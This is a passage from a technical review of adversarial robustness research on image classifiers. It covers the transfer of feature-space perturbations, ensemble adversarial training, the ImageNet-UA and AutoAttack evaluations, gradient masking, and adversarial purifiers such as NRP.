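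The final feature vector in a standard ResNet-18 has 512 features, which gives an average absolute ratio of $\sqrt{2/(512\pi)}\approx0.035$. A latent perturbation that changes the first network's score by 1 typically changes the second's by a few hundredths, and that change is as likely to be in the opposite direction as in the same one. The probability that the absolute ratio reaches 0.2 is at most $2e^{-10.22}$, or about 0.00007.

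The typical ratio shrinks fairly slowly as the number of features grows, halving between 512 and 2,048 features. But the probability of reaching any fixed ratio, such as 0.2, falls exponentially. Gupta and colleagues blur this distinction when they introduce the result as showing that the size of the harm falls exponentially.

Real networks differ in ways that a random rotation doesn't capture, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge. A layer that ends in a ReLU cannot output negative values, but a rotation of its features usually would. Two copies of such a layer could more plausibly have the same channels in a different order. If most of the weights in $w$ have the same sign, reordering the channels preserves much of the attack's effect. Convolutional feature maps also keep their spatial layout, so the top left of one network's map corresponds to the top left of another's. The figure of 0.035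 therefore describes an extreme case, and experiments are needed to measure how well the examples transfer in practice.

### The test with ten ResNet-18 networks

Gupta and colleagues trained ten ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, each to about 95% accuracy. The networks differed only in their random seeds. They took 20 images from one class and searched for a single perturbation that made the source network classify all of them as a chosen second class. They applied the perturbation either to the pixels or to the activations at layer 1, 5, 7 or 9.

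The pixel perturbations fooled the other networks about as often as they fooled the source network, or slightly less often. The latent perturbations worked well on the source network but rarely transferred. Enlarging them made them more effective on the source network but didn't improve transfer. Computing them on three, five or seven networks at once didn't improve it either, although this is a common way to make pixel attacks transfer better.

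Layer 1 was a partial exception, with some transfer in some runs. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the networks' representations have not yet diverged much at that layer. This fits the theory, since the first layer is closest to the pixels, which all the networks share.

The comparison between pixel and latent perturbations is not perfectly even, because Gupta and colleagues let each pixel or activation change by 0.25 to 1.0, and the same number can be a large change in one layer and a small one in another. If the pixel values run from 0 to 1, even the smallest of these budgets is about 64/255, which is four times the benchmark's budget and plainly visible. A perturbation that large could add parts of the target class to the image, which other networks would recognise for the same reason a person might. The latent perturbations' failure to transfer is more convincing, because they succeeded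 on the source model and still did not transfer when they were larger.

### Why this doesn't contradict SSP

SSP uses hidden features only to choose how to change the pixels, so it doesn't transfer a vector from one network's hidden layer to another's. Images that SSP made by attacking one of the two equivalent networks in the proof would have the same effect on the other.

If SSP used Euclidean distance and $Q$ were a rotation, it would follow the same gradients on both networks, because rotating the features does not change the distances between them. Naseer and colleagues ran SSP with mean absolute error, which depends on the coordinates, so their version could produce different images on the two networks, although each image would still fool both networks or neither.

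None of this is evidence that SSP transfers *better* than output-loss attacks. The proof assumes that the two networks compute the same function, so every change in the pixels transfers perfectly, however the attacker chose it. Real source and victim models compute different functions, and the experiment with ten networks did not include a pixel attack that maximises feature distortion.

### What changes when representations line up

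Latent perturbations can transfer between two networks that use nearly the same coordinates for their features. In the proof, this corresponds to $Q$ being close to the identity matrix and $R$ being close to 1. Gupta and colleagues found that perturbations transferred between fine-tuned versions of the same language model, whose activations had stayed closely aligned, but very little between language models that different developers had trained separately.

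Alignment here has to mean more than a similar arrangement of examples. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), a common similarity measure, compares the pattern of similarities among inputs in one network with the pattern in another. Its usual linear form gives a perfect score to two sets of features that differ only by a rotation. The two networks in the proof would therefore get a perfect CKA score when $Q$ is a rotation, even though latent perturbations barely transfer between them. Gupta and colleagues found CKA scores as high as 0.99 for some pairs of separately trained language models, while the average cosine similarity between their activations, which depends on the coordinates, was below 0.05.

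If an attacker knew $Q$, they could translate the perturbation instead of copying it. Adding $Q^{-1}\delta$ to the second network's features changes its score by $w\cdot QQ^{-1}\delta=w\cdot\delta$, the same change that $\delta$ causes in the first. But the attacker would need both networks' activations on the same inputs to estimate $Q$, and would have to change the second network's activations directly to apply the translated perturbation. An attacker with that much access could usually attack the second network without relying on transfer.

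## Setting a fair test of robustness to unseen attacks

An attack is unseen only if it played no part in deciding how to train the network. A researcher who trains on feature-space examples has to choose a source network, a layer, a distance, a budget and a stopping point. If they try twenty combinations, run the "unseen" attacks on each and report the best, those attacks are no longer unseen, even though none of them produced a training image. The researcher should therefore fix the test attacks, their strengths and the measure of success before training starts.

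Luck alone can make the best of many runs look good. If twenty settings all had a true accuracy near 50% and their errors on 1,000 test images were independent, the best score would be about three percentage points too high on average. Testing every setting on the same images shrinks this effect, but random differences between training runs add to it.

### Why transferable examples might make good training data

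The argument from transferability to training value has three premises:

1. Transferable examples exploit weaknesses that many models share.
2. Training on these examples removes those weaknesses.
3. Unseen attacks rely on the same weaknesses.

The argument works only if the errors two models make on the same image have a common cause that training could remove. The first premise is true by definition only in the weaker sense that an image that fools both models is one they both get wrong.

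Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed such a cause. They define a feature very broadly, as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. With two classes labelled $y=\pm1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after an attacker has chosen the worst perturbation $\delta$ within the budget:

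$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]\ge\rho>0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0$$

Useful features that fail the second condition are non-robust. Ordinary training rewards any useful feature, which would explain why different networks learn many of the same non-robust ones. A perturbation that reverses those features in one network should then reverse them in another.

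To test this, Ilyas and colleagues slightly perturbed each CIFAR-10 training image until an ordinary network assigned it to another class, then relabelled it with that class. The new training set looks mislabelled to a person. Yet a new network trained on it classified 63.3% of normal test images correctly when the new classes were chosen at random, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. The perturbations must therefore contain patterns that also predict the class in real photographs.

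They then trained five network designs on a relabelled set built with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that learned most from this set. This is the expected result if transfer comes from shared non-robust features, though five designs are a small sample.

Some adversarial examples have a different cause. Ilyas and colleagues cite work by Preetum Nakkiran, who deliberately built perturbations that do not transfer and found that a network could not learn a good classifier from them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such examples "adversarial bugs", or blind spots of one particular set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes how useful non-robust features are, arguing that if they were as useful as natural ones, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone.

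The argument does not depend on that dispute, because a shared weakness could be worth removing even if it is not a useful feature. A bigger gap is that Ilyas and colleagues used perturbations that push an image towards a chosen class, whereas SSP pushes features away from their clean values in no particular direction. SSP may therefore destroy information about the true class without adding evidence for another. The relabelling experiment does not show which of these effects makes SSP's images transfer.

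### What training on other models' examples removes

Ensemble adversarial training is the most direct test of whether training on transferred examples removes weaknesses. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr and colleagues trained an Inception v3 on ImageNet and replaced half the images in each batch with one-step adversarial examples. They rotated the source of these examples between the network being trained and two or three fixed networks. They then attacked the trained network with examples made on other networks not used in training, using five attack algorithms, all with a budget of 16/256.

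The table gives error rates in percent. "White-box" means the attacker has full access to the trained network. The last column gives the error rate under the most successful of twenty transferred attacks.

| Adversarial examples used in training | Clean images | White-box, one step | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0 | 69.6 | 51.2 |
| From the network itself | 22.0 | 26.6 | 40.8 |
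| From itself and two fixed networks | 23.6 | 30.0 | 34.0 |
| From itself and three fixed networks | 24.2 | 43.3 | 33.4 |

Training on examples from fixed networks clearly helped against transferred attacks. But iterative white-box attacks fooled the networks trained this way about as often as they fooled the one trained only on its own examples. Most of the weaknesses therefore remained, and training mainly made them harder to exploit with examples made on another network. That may be enough when an attacker can only transfer examples, but it falls well short of the second premise.

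Adding a third fixed network barely changed the results against transferred attacks. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes mainly from decoupling, meaning that the network being trained cannot weaken the attack, and much less from a greater variety of examples. SSP also uses a fixed network, so a gain from training on SSP examples could come entirely from decoupling. In that case, output-loss examples from the same fixed network would work just as well.

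*Defense That Attacks* (2025) gives another reason to doubt that adversarial training removes the weaknesses networks share. Across 36 architectures, including convolutional networks and transformers, it finds that adversarial examples made on adversarially trained networks transfer better than those made on ordinary ones.

Tramèr and colleagues had found the opposite with one-step attacks. Examples from an ordinary Inception v3 caused a 39.2% error rate on Inception v4, compared with 31.1% for examples from the adversarially trained version. The two results are probably compatible, because one-step training had masked that network's gradients, making them a poor guide for computing attacks.

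The evidence that shared weaknesses can be removed is stronger. Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the CIFAR-10 training images to contain mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on these images produced a fairly robust classifier, while training on images rebuilt from an ordinary network's features produced almost no robustness. But this method needs a robust network to begin with, so it doesn't show that adding transferable examples to the training set would have the same effect.

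### Separating transferability from strength

No published study seems to have varied how well training examples transfer while holding attack strength fixed, and then measured robustness to unseen attacks.

Nakkiran's perturbations come closest, since he deliberately made them non-transferable. However, he tested whether a network could learn to classify ordinary images from them, not whether training on them with correct labels makes a network robust.

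*Towards Robustness against Unsuspicious Adversarial Examples* (2020) measured robustness after training on a more transferable attack. Its "dual-perturbation" attack transferred up to 40% better than PGD, and networks trained on it typically resisted examples transferred from ordinary networks and from PGD-trained ones. But the attack had two Euclidean budgets, 2.0 and 20.0, while PGD had a single budget of 2.0, so the extra resistance could come from training on larger perturbations.

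Strength is also hard to hold fixed when the examples come from a separate source network, because examples that fool the network in training more often are both stronger attacks on it and more transferable. A fair comparison would need two sets of examples that raise the loss of the network in training by the same amount and differ only in how often they fool other networks. Matching the sets on how often they fool the source network would not be enough.

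### How different the test attack is

Whether unseen attacks rely on the same weaknesses probably depends on how different they are from the training attack. Suppose a researcher trains a network on SSP examples with a budget of 8/255. Possible tests fall into four grades:

| What changes | Example of a test |
|---|---|
| The algorithm, within the same budget | PGD on the classification loss at 8/255 |
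| The norm that limits the perturbation | An attack limited by Euclidean length |
| The kind of change | Adversarial fog, or warping the image |
| The task | An attack on an object detector |

Changing only the algorithm is the weakest test. PGD never generated a training image here, so it counts as unseen, but every image it can produce was also available to SSP. Success would mean that the training covered the budget well, which is already the aim of ordinary adversarial training. Using a new source network with the same algorithm and budget is a similarly weak test. Tramèr and colleagues ran all their transferred attacks within the budget used in training, so their results provide little evidence about other norms or other kinds of change.

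Tramèr and colleagues also prove a bound on a model's error under a future transferred attack, given its robustness to the attacks used in training. The bound holds only if the new attack is not much stronger, on average, than the training attacks.

How unfamiliar an attack under a new norm is depends on its budget. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. If these run from 0 to 1, any perturbation with a Euclidean length of at most 8/255 also satisfies the training limit of 8/255 per value, so an attack with that budget would test nothing new. A Euclidean budget of 0.5 lets the attacker move a single value by half the scale, about sixteen times the training limit. But if the attacker spreads the same length evenly over the image, each value moves by only 2.3/255. The researcher should report how many of the successful perturbations break the training limit.

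Fog and warping are harder to describe with any pixel budget. Moving an edge sideways by one pixel is barely visible, but it can completely change the pixel values along that edge.

Changing the task tests whether the protection depends on the original classifier. This is easiest for an image purifier like that of Naseer and colleagues, which can go in front of a detector without retraining. In latent adversarial training, where the adversary changes activations directly, "unseen" can also refer to a whole class of attack left out of training. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) use the idea this way in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*.

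The grade does not measure how strong an attack is. Light fog may be much easier to withstand than PGD, even though it differs more from the training examples.

### ImageNet-UA and its attacks

ImageNet-UA is a set of attacks for testing robustness to changes absent from training. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019) describes two versions, the original by Kang, Sun and colleagues and a later revision by Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues.

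The original version reserves six attacks for testing. Three simulate fog, snow and striped "Gabor" noise. Of the others, one warps the image, one perturbs it in JPEG's compressed form, and one alters pixels while limiting the sum of the changes. Kang and colleagues run each attack at six strengths, because results from a weak version can be misleading. For example, a network trained on Euclidean perturbations seemed to cope well with slight warping but failed when the warping was stronger.

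They also adjust each score for the attack's difficulty. A score of 50 against fog means that, over the six strengths, a network classified half as many images correctly as networks trained on fog.

Using this version, Kang and colleagues found that training with larger per-pixel perturbations can reduce robustness to unseen attacks. They trained ResNet-50 networks on a 100-class subset of ImageNet:

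| Training budget | Clean accuracy | Score against per-pixel attacks | Mean score against the six test attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8/255 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Training at 4/255 greatly improved both scores, so the different attacks must exploit some of the same weaknesses. Beyond 8/255, protection against the familiar attack kept improving for a while as protection against unseen attacks got worse. This is evidence against a strong form of the third premise, that one set of weaknesses explains every kind of attack.

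Kaufmann and colleagues expanded the suite to nineteen attacks. Each one is a function $A$ that takes an image $x$ and some adjustable settings $\delta$, such as the brightness of individual snowflakes:

$$x' = A(x,\delta), \qquad \|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon$$

The attacker runs PGD on these settings instead of on the pixels, and $\epsilon$ controls how far the settings can move. Because $A$ is differentiable, the gradient shows which snowflakes to brighten to cause an error.

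The final test uses eight of the attacks, and researchers can use the other eleven to tune a defence without compromising the test. Of the eight, Elastic warps the image, JPEG perturbs its compressed form, Snow adds flakes, and Gabor adds striped noise. Wood overlays rings like those in timber, Glitch shifts the colours within horizontal bars, Kaleidoscope adds coloured polygons, and Pixel makes parts of the image blocky. The main score, UA2, is the average accuracy over these eight attacks at medium strength. Kaufmann and colleagues ran a human study to check that images remain recognisable at this strength.

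These results are for the full ImageNet, and all figures are percentages:

| Network and training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD at 4/255 | UA2 | Accuracy under the most damaging of the eight attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.1 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-50, per-pixel perturbations at 8/255 | 54.5 | 38.9 | 10.0 | 0.7 |
| ResNet-50, Euclidean perturbations | 56.1 | 34.1 | 13.9 | 0.3 |
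| ConvNeXt-V2-large, no adversarial training | 87.3 | 0.0 | 19.2 | 0.0 |
| ViT-base, per-pixel perturbations at 4/255 | 76.8 | 57.1 | 25.8 | 8.1 |

ConvNeXt-V2-large, a modern convolutional network, did better on UA2 than either adversarially trained ResNet-50, although PGD fooled it every time. A comparison between defences therefore has to use the same architecture and training data, or a better network could be mistaken for a better defence.

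Kaufmann and colleagues recommend Euclidean training as a baseline because it outperformed per-pixel training on UA2. For the two ResNet-50s in the table, though, that advantage comes entirely from the JPEG attack, where accuracy was 39.7% with Euclidean training and 6.9% with per-pixel training. Over the other seven attacks, accuracy averaged 10.2% with Euclidean training and 10.4% with per-pixel training.

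### Average accuracy and the worst attack for each image

An average such as UA2 measures robustness against an attacker who picks one attack without knowing which will work. Many real attackers can try several attacks on an image and keep whichever one succeeds. Measuring robustness against them means counting an image as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack.

The two measures can be very different. The results below are invented:

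| Image | PGD | Euclidean attack | Fog | Warping | All four attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wrong | right | right | right | wrong |
| 2 | right | wrong | right | right | wrong |
| 3 | right | right | wrong | right | wrong |
| 4 | right | right | right | wrong | wrong |
| 5 | right | right | right | right | right |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 20% |

The average accuracy and the accuracy under the worst single attack are both 80%, but an attacker who can choose an attack for each image reduces accuracy to 20%. If every attack had fooled the network only on image 1, accuracy would be 80% in every column, including the last.

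Real defences can have gaps this large. One network in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) has an average accuracy of 35.3% over twelve attacks, but 2.8% under the most damaging one. Its accuracy appears to be 0.26% when the attacker can choose the best attack for each image. In a 2017 competition that Tramèr and colleagues describe, the winning defence averaged 95.3% over all the submitted attacks but fell to 11.8% on some of them.

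MultiRobustBench, a later benchmark by Dai and colleagues, tests 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths each. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of work on robustness, the models do worse than random guessing when the attacker can choose the worst attack. This result depends partly on how strong the strongest attacks are, so it needs to be read together with results at lower strengths. A worst-case test also takes a lot of compute, which grows with the number of attacks times the number of strengths.

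### AutoAttack and the signs of gradient masking

A robust accuracy is only as reliable as the attack used to measure it. For attacks within a norm budget, the usual standard is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein (2020) introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. It combines four attacks:

- APGD-CE is a version of PGD that raises the usual classification loss and adjusts its own step size.
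- APGD-DLR works in the same way but uses a different loss, the difference of logits ratio.
- FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class.
- Square Attack changes square patches at random and keeps the changes that help, so it needs no gradients.

The difference of logits ratio helps when a network is very confident. If one class has a probability of almost 1, the gradient of the usual loss can become too small for a computer to represent accurately. Write $z_i$ for the score of class $i$ before the scores become probabilities, and $z_{(1)}\ge z_{(2)}\ge z_{(3)}$ for the three highest scores. The loss is

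$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y)=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

Multiplying every score by ten makes a network far more confident, but it leaves this ratio unchanged.

AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four of its attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein found that some of the attacks failed badly on certain classifiers, but at least one always worked well. AutoAttack uses the same settings for every defence, so researchers can't make their defence look better by tuning the attack poorly. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses AutoAttack to rank defences. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) counts more than 120 defences on it, and notes that the leaderboard lists the lowest accuracy that any known attack has achieved against each one.

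That second figure is useful because AutoAttack is not an adaptive attack, meaning it doesn't account for how a particular defence works. Testing a purifier, for example, requires an attacker that computes gradients through the purifier and the classifier together. AutoAttack also stays within a norm budget, so it can't replace tests that use fog or warping.

Several results suggest that masked gradients are misleading the attack:

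- Accuracy keeps falling as the attack takes more steps. Some fall is normal, but the researcher should add steps until accuracy levels off and report that value.
- Transferred examples do more damage than white-box ones. An attacker with full access could always use the transferred examples, so a white-box attack that does worse has simply failed to find the best perturbation.
- A random step or a gradient-free attack works better than following the gradient.

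Tramèr and colleagues saw two of these signs in the Inception v3 trained only on its own one-step examples. A one-step white-box attack caused a 26.6% error rate, while examples transferred from Inception v4 caused 36.3%. Replacing the first half of the white-box attack with a random step raised the error rate to 64.8%. A two-step gradient attack reached only 58.3%, so a random step was more useful than a step along the network's own gradient. On an ordinary Inception v3, the two-step attack was stronger than the attack with the random step.

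### Controls that isolate the effect of feature space

If a network trained on SSP examples does better against unseen attacks than an ordinary network, the gain could have several explanations simpler than the use of feature space. To rule them out, the researcher has to train other networks with the same architecture, images and data augmentation.

**Random perturbations.** One network should train on images in which every pixel value moves up or down at random by the full budget. If it improves as much as the SSP network, the gain comes from training on noisy images, and optimising the noise was unnecessary. This is plausible because methods without an adversary can help against unseen attacks. For example, AugMix, which mixes randomly altered copies of an image, raised a ResNet-50's mean score in the original ImageNet-UA from 13.2 to 23.2.

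Another network should train on examples from an output-loss attack of equal strength, such as PGD, computed on the same fixed source network and within the same pixel budget. The researcher can adjust the number of steps until both attacks fool the network in training equally often. Both attacks must use the same source, because otherwise the researcher would mistake the benefit of decoupling for a benefit of feature space. If training on SSP examples still gives better robustness to unseen attacks, the advantage must come from how SSP chooses its perturbations.

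Each method should get the same total compute, including what it uses to generate examples and train any extra networks. Matching the number of steps would not equalize compute, because an SSP step takes less than a PGD step. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) reports the compute each method used in its MultiRobustBench results. More compute does not guarantee better results. When Kang and colleagues trained on per-pixel and Euclidean attacks together, they used twice the compute of Euclidean training alone, but the best mean score rose only from 50.7 to 50.9.

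As in a test of transfer, the researcher should tune both attacks equally, including the choice of layer for SSP, without using the test attacks. The researcher could tune on the eleven attacks that Kaufmann and colleagues set aside for this.

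## Training an image purifier on feature-space examples

A purifier is a network that cleans an image before it reaches a classifier. The classifier stays as it is, so one purifier can in principle protect many models. Naseer and colleagues designed their feature-distortion attack, SSP, to supply training images for a purifier called the Neural Representation Purifier (NRP). NRP did far better than earlier purifiers in their 2020 tests but much worse in a 2026 benchmark.

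They preferred a purifier to adversarial training partly because adversarial training protects only one model on one task. It also reduces accuracy. In their example, PGD training with a budget of only 2/255 lowers a ResNet-50's accuracy on clean ImageNet photographs from 76% to 64%.

### How NRP learns to clean an image

Besides the purifier $P$, training uses two other networks. A VGG classifier, already trained on ImageNet, supplies the features $\phi$ and never changes. A critic $C$ learns to tell clean images from purified ones. Each round of training goes as follows:

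1. Take a batch of clean images $x$ and run SSP on the VGG network to get perturbed images $x'$.
2. Pass the perturbed images through the purifier to get $P(x')$.
3. Compare $P(x')$ with the clean images and update the purifier to reduce a weighted sum of three losses.
4. Update the critic so that it separates $x$ from $P(x')$ more reliably.

The feature, pixel and adversarial losses are

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{feat}}=\mathrm{mean}\,\big|\phi(P(x'))-\phi(x)\big|, \qquad \mathcal L_{\mathrm{img}}=\|P(x')-x\|_2, \qquad \mathcal L_{\mathrm{adv}}=-\log\sigma\big(C(P(x'))-C(x)\big)$$

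and the purifier minimises

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{feat}}+0.01\,\mathcal L_{\mathrm{img}}+0.005\,\mathcal L_{\mathrm{adv}}$$

The feature loss is the same kind of distance that SSP maximises, so the purifier learns to reverse what the attack did to the VGG features. The pixel loss encourages smooth images, since adversarial perturbations look rather like noise. The adversarial loss helps to restore fine texture. The function $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and the loss is low when the critic scores the purified image higher than the clean one. The loss is 2.13 if the purified image scores 2 points lower, and 0.13 if it scores 2 points higher.

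Naseer and colleagues trained NRP on 25,000 random photographs from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. They resized the photographs to 480 by 480 pixels, trained on random crops of 128 by 128, and used no labels. Training took 28 hours on four GPUs. They compare this with an adversarially trained ResNet-152 that took 52 hours on 128 GPUs, about 60 times as much GPU time.

Image restoration networks often add the input directly to the output, so they only have to learn a correction. Naseer and colleagues left out this shortcut because it could carry the perturbation straight through to the classifier.

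The paper describes the training as a min-max problem, like ordinary adversarial training, but the attack targets the fixed VGG network and ignores the purifier. Apart from its random starting noise, SSP would produce the same perturbed photographs throughout training. Training the purifier therefore can't weaken the attack, but the purifier is also never trained against an attack aimed at it.

### Results against the attacks of 2020

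In the main test, Naseer and colleagues put NRP in front of an Inception-ResNet v2 already trained with ensemble adversarial training. They computed the attacks on other networks, with a budget of 16/255. The hardest attacks used four source models at once: Inception v3, Inception v4, an ordinary Inception-ResNet v2 and a ResNet-152. The table gives the success rates of these ensemble attacks in percent, so lower numbers mean a better defence. The attack in the last column combines DIM with a translation-invariant method, which smooths the gradient so that the perturbation depends less on its exact position.

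| Defence | FGSM | MI-FGSM | DIM | DIM, translation-invariant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 38.1 | 67.7 | 82.5 | 83.4 |
| Total-variation smoothing | 30.0 | 50.1 | 64.1 | 79.8 |
| Random resizing and padding | 13.8 | 32.8 | 51.7 | 81.4 |
| HGD, an earlier denoiser | 4.9 | 38.6 | 57.7 | 82.6 |
| APE-GAN, an earlier purifier | 32.0 | 44.6 | 59.6 | 74.5 |
| NRP | 3.7 | 10.1 | 11.4 | 31.9 |

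Naseer and colleagues emphasise the drop from HGD's 82.6% to NRP's 31.9%, and elsewhere the drop from total-variation smoothing's 79.8%. APE-GAN did better than both and was the best earlier defence against this attack, but NRP still beat it by more than 40 percentage points. NRP had almost no advantage over HGD against FGSM, and HGD was slightly better when the images came from Inception v3 or v4 alone.

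NRP leads the earlier defences partly because they performed so poorly. When the translation-invariant attack used only the ResNet-152, it fooled the same classifier 47.7% of the time with no purifier. All seven earlier defences raised that rate, to between 50.4% and 63.9%. NRP still improved on using no purifier, reducing the rate to 17.8%.

NRP did even better against the cross-domain attack (CDA), an earlier attack by some of the same researchers. CDA trains a generator network to produce perturbations, and the generator can learn from pictures, such as comics or paintings, that are quite unlike the ones it later attacks. For the results below, the generator learned from ImageNet photographs and the perturbation budget was 16/255. Classification scores are accuracies in percent. The other scores are mean average precision, a standard measure of how well a model finds and outlines objects,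 for the Mask R-CNN network.

| Task | Clean, no purifier | Clean, NRP | CDA, no purifier | CDA, NRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 97.8 | 95.6 | 30.9 | 96.0 |
| Object detection | 59.9 | 54.4 | 8.1 | 50.3 |
| Segmentation | 56.8 | 51.3 | 7.3 | 47.3 |

Accuracy was slightly higher under attack than on clean images, probably by chance. It may also be because NRP was trained only on perturbed images and so handles them a little better. The generators trained on comics and paintings did slightly better against NRP, but classification accuracy stayed above 94% in both cases.

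The purifier lowered scores on clean images by about 5.5 points each in detection and segmentation, compared with 2.2 points in classification. Light JPEG compression lowered a detector's clean score by only 2.3 points, but it gave almost no protection against the attack at this budget.

The attacks in the classification tests all stay within the same kind of per-pixel limit as SSP, so only their algorithms are new to NRP. The detection and segmentation results are stronger evidence that NRP generalises, because it had never trained with a detector and needed no retraining. However, the conditions favoured NRP in two ways. It had trained on photographs from MS-COCO, which researchers usually use to train and test Mask R-CNN, and the attack's generator had trained against a classifier rather than the detector. Naseer and colleagues did not measure accuracy under fog, warping or attacks with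 a Euclidean limit.

### Whether SSP was the reason

To find out how much the training images mattered, Naseer and colleagues trained one version of the same purifier to remove random Gaussian noise and another on FGSM examples. Against the strongest ensemble attack, the noise-trained version offered little protection, the FGSM version did somewhat better, and the SSP version did best.

The comparison with Gaussian noise shows that the purifier's advantage depends on training with adversarial perturbations, not simply on learning to smooth noisy photographs.

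The comparison with FGSM is much weaker evidence about feature space. FGSM takes one step and uses the output loss, while SSP takes many steps and uses hidden features, so either difference could explain the result. The two attacks also differ greatly in strength. Inception v3 correctly classified 32.6% of the FGSM images that Naseer and colleagues computed on VGG-16, but only 5.3% of the SSP images.

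The ablation lacks a control in which the same purifier is trained on a strong iterative output-loss attack. DIM, computed on the same VGG network, would have been a natural choice, since it came much closer to SSP in that test. The ablation therefore supports training on strong perturbations but doesn't show that they have to come from feature space.

Removing the pixel loss made the purifier only slightly worse, but without the feature loss it failed to converge to anything useful. NRP therefore uses feature space both to perturb the training images, through SSP, and to evaluate the purified images, through the feature loss. A purifier could keep the feature loss but train on ordinary output-loss examples. If that version did as well as NRP, the benefit would come from the feature loss rather than from the feature-space perturbations.

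### A denoiser trained on class activation features

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Removing Adversarial Noise in Class Activation Feature Space*, trained a similar purifier but used an attack that distorts different features. They were concerned about error amplification, in which a small perturbation left after cleaning could grow as it passes through the classifier and still cause an error. They therefore used features from the last convolutional layer, where the remaining perturbation has already had many layers to grow.

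They also weighted the features by their importance to the prediction. Write $f_k$ for the activations in channel $k$ of that layer and $w_k^c$ for the weight that connects the channel to class $c$. The class activation feature of the channel is

$$\varphi_k = w_k^{c}\, f_k$$

where $c$ is the class that the network predicts, so the method needs no true label. Adding up these features over all channels gives a class activation map, which highlights the parts of an image that contributed to the prediction. The attack maximises the Euclidean distance between the clean and perturbed features within a per-pixel budget. This deals with a weakness of SSP, which can spend its budget on features that hardly affect the answer.

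The published attack starts from the clean image, but a working version presumably adds random noise first, for the same reason as SSP.

Zhou and colleagues trained the denoiser with two versions of the feature loss. The first measures the distance between the weighted features $\varphi$. The second is the distance between the plain features plus the distance between the class weights. The second version worked better, with a 12.8% error rate against PGD on CIFAR-10, compared with 15.5% for the first. But the class weights are fixed for each predicted class, so a small change in the image normally leaves them unchanged and the added term has no useful gradient. In effect, the better denoiser learned to restore the plain features of the last convolutional layer. Weighting by class may help the attack, but these results give no reason to use it in the denoiser's loss.

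The next table gives error rates on CIFAR-10 with a VGG-19 classifier. PGD, AutoAttack and translation-invariant DIM limit how much each pixel changes, by default to 8/255. DDN looks for a small Euclidean perturbation. The spatial attack warps the image, and the Wasserstein attack instead limits how far brightness moves between pixels.

| Attack | Adversarial training | HGD | Class activation denoiser |
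|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.3 | 7.6 | 8.9 |
| DDN | 18.1 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| PGD | 31.8 | 46.9 | 12.8 |
| AutoAttack | 30.6 | 45.7 | 11.8 |
| Translation-invariant DIM | 31.8 | 35.5 | 26.6 |
| Spatial | 21.2 | 20.0 | 18.2 |
| Wasserstein | 39.7 | 46.9 | 35.6 |

The denoiser's lead is large against PGD and AutoAttack but small against the spatial and Wasserstein attacks, which differ most from its training examples. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, adversarial training was clearly better against two of the attacks. The Wasserstein attack caused a 45.3% error rate after adversarial training and 58.1% with the denoiser. For translation-invariant DIM, the rates were 40.1% and 58.6%.

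HGD is also at a disadvantage in this comparison. Zhou and colleagues trained it and the other earlier denoisers on examples from the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for a small Euclidean perturbation. HGD did as well as the new denoiser against DDN, an attack of the same kind, but much worse against PGD. The gap on PGD may be due more to the mismatch between Carlini–Wagner examples and PGD than to the value of class activation features.

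The AutoAttack results also look too good for a test in which the attacker has full access to the defended model. The adversarially trained VGG-19 had a 30.6% error rate, so it kept 69.4% accuracy. In *ZeroPur*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024) compared adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 at the same budget, and the best, a much larger network, kept 63.9% under AutoAttack. Zhou and colleagues probably computed the attack images on an undefended VGG-19, in which case the table measures how well those images transfer to a defended one.

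Zhou and colleagues ran something close to the control that the NRP study lacks. They also trained their denoiser on PGD and Carlini–Wagner examples, and report that the feature-space examples gave better protection against unseen attacks. This is better evidence for feature-space training than the FGSM comparison, because PGD is a strong iterative attack on the output loss. But it is still fairly weak evidence, because it is one comparison on small images with an attacker who probably ignored the denoiser, and especially because the denoiser did badly once the attacker took it into account.

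### When the attacker knows about the purifier

An attacker who knows about a purifier can choose perturbations that survive it. One way is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). At each step, the attacker runs the image through the purifier and the classifier to find the loss. When computing the gradient, they replace the purifier with a simpler function, usually one that returns the image unchanged.

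BPDA suits defences whose gradients are missing or useless, but an attacker who has the weights of a purifier such as NRP can compute its true gradient.

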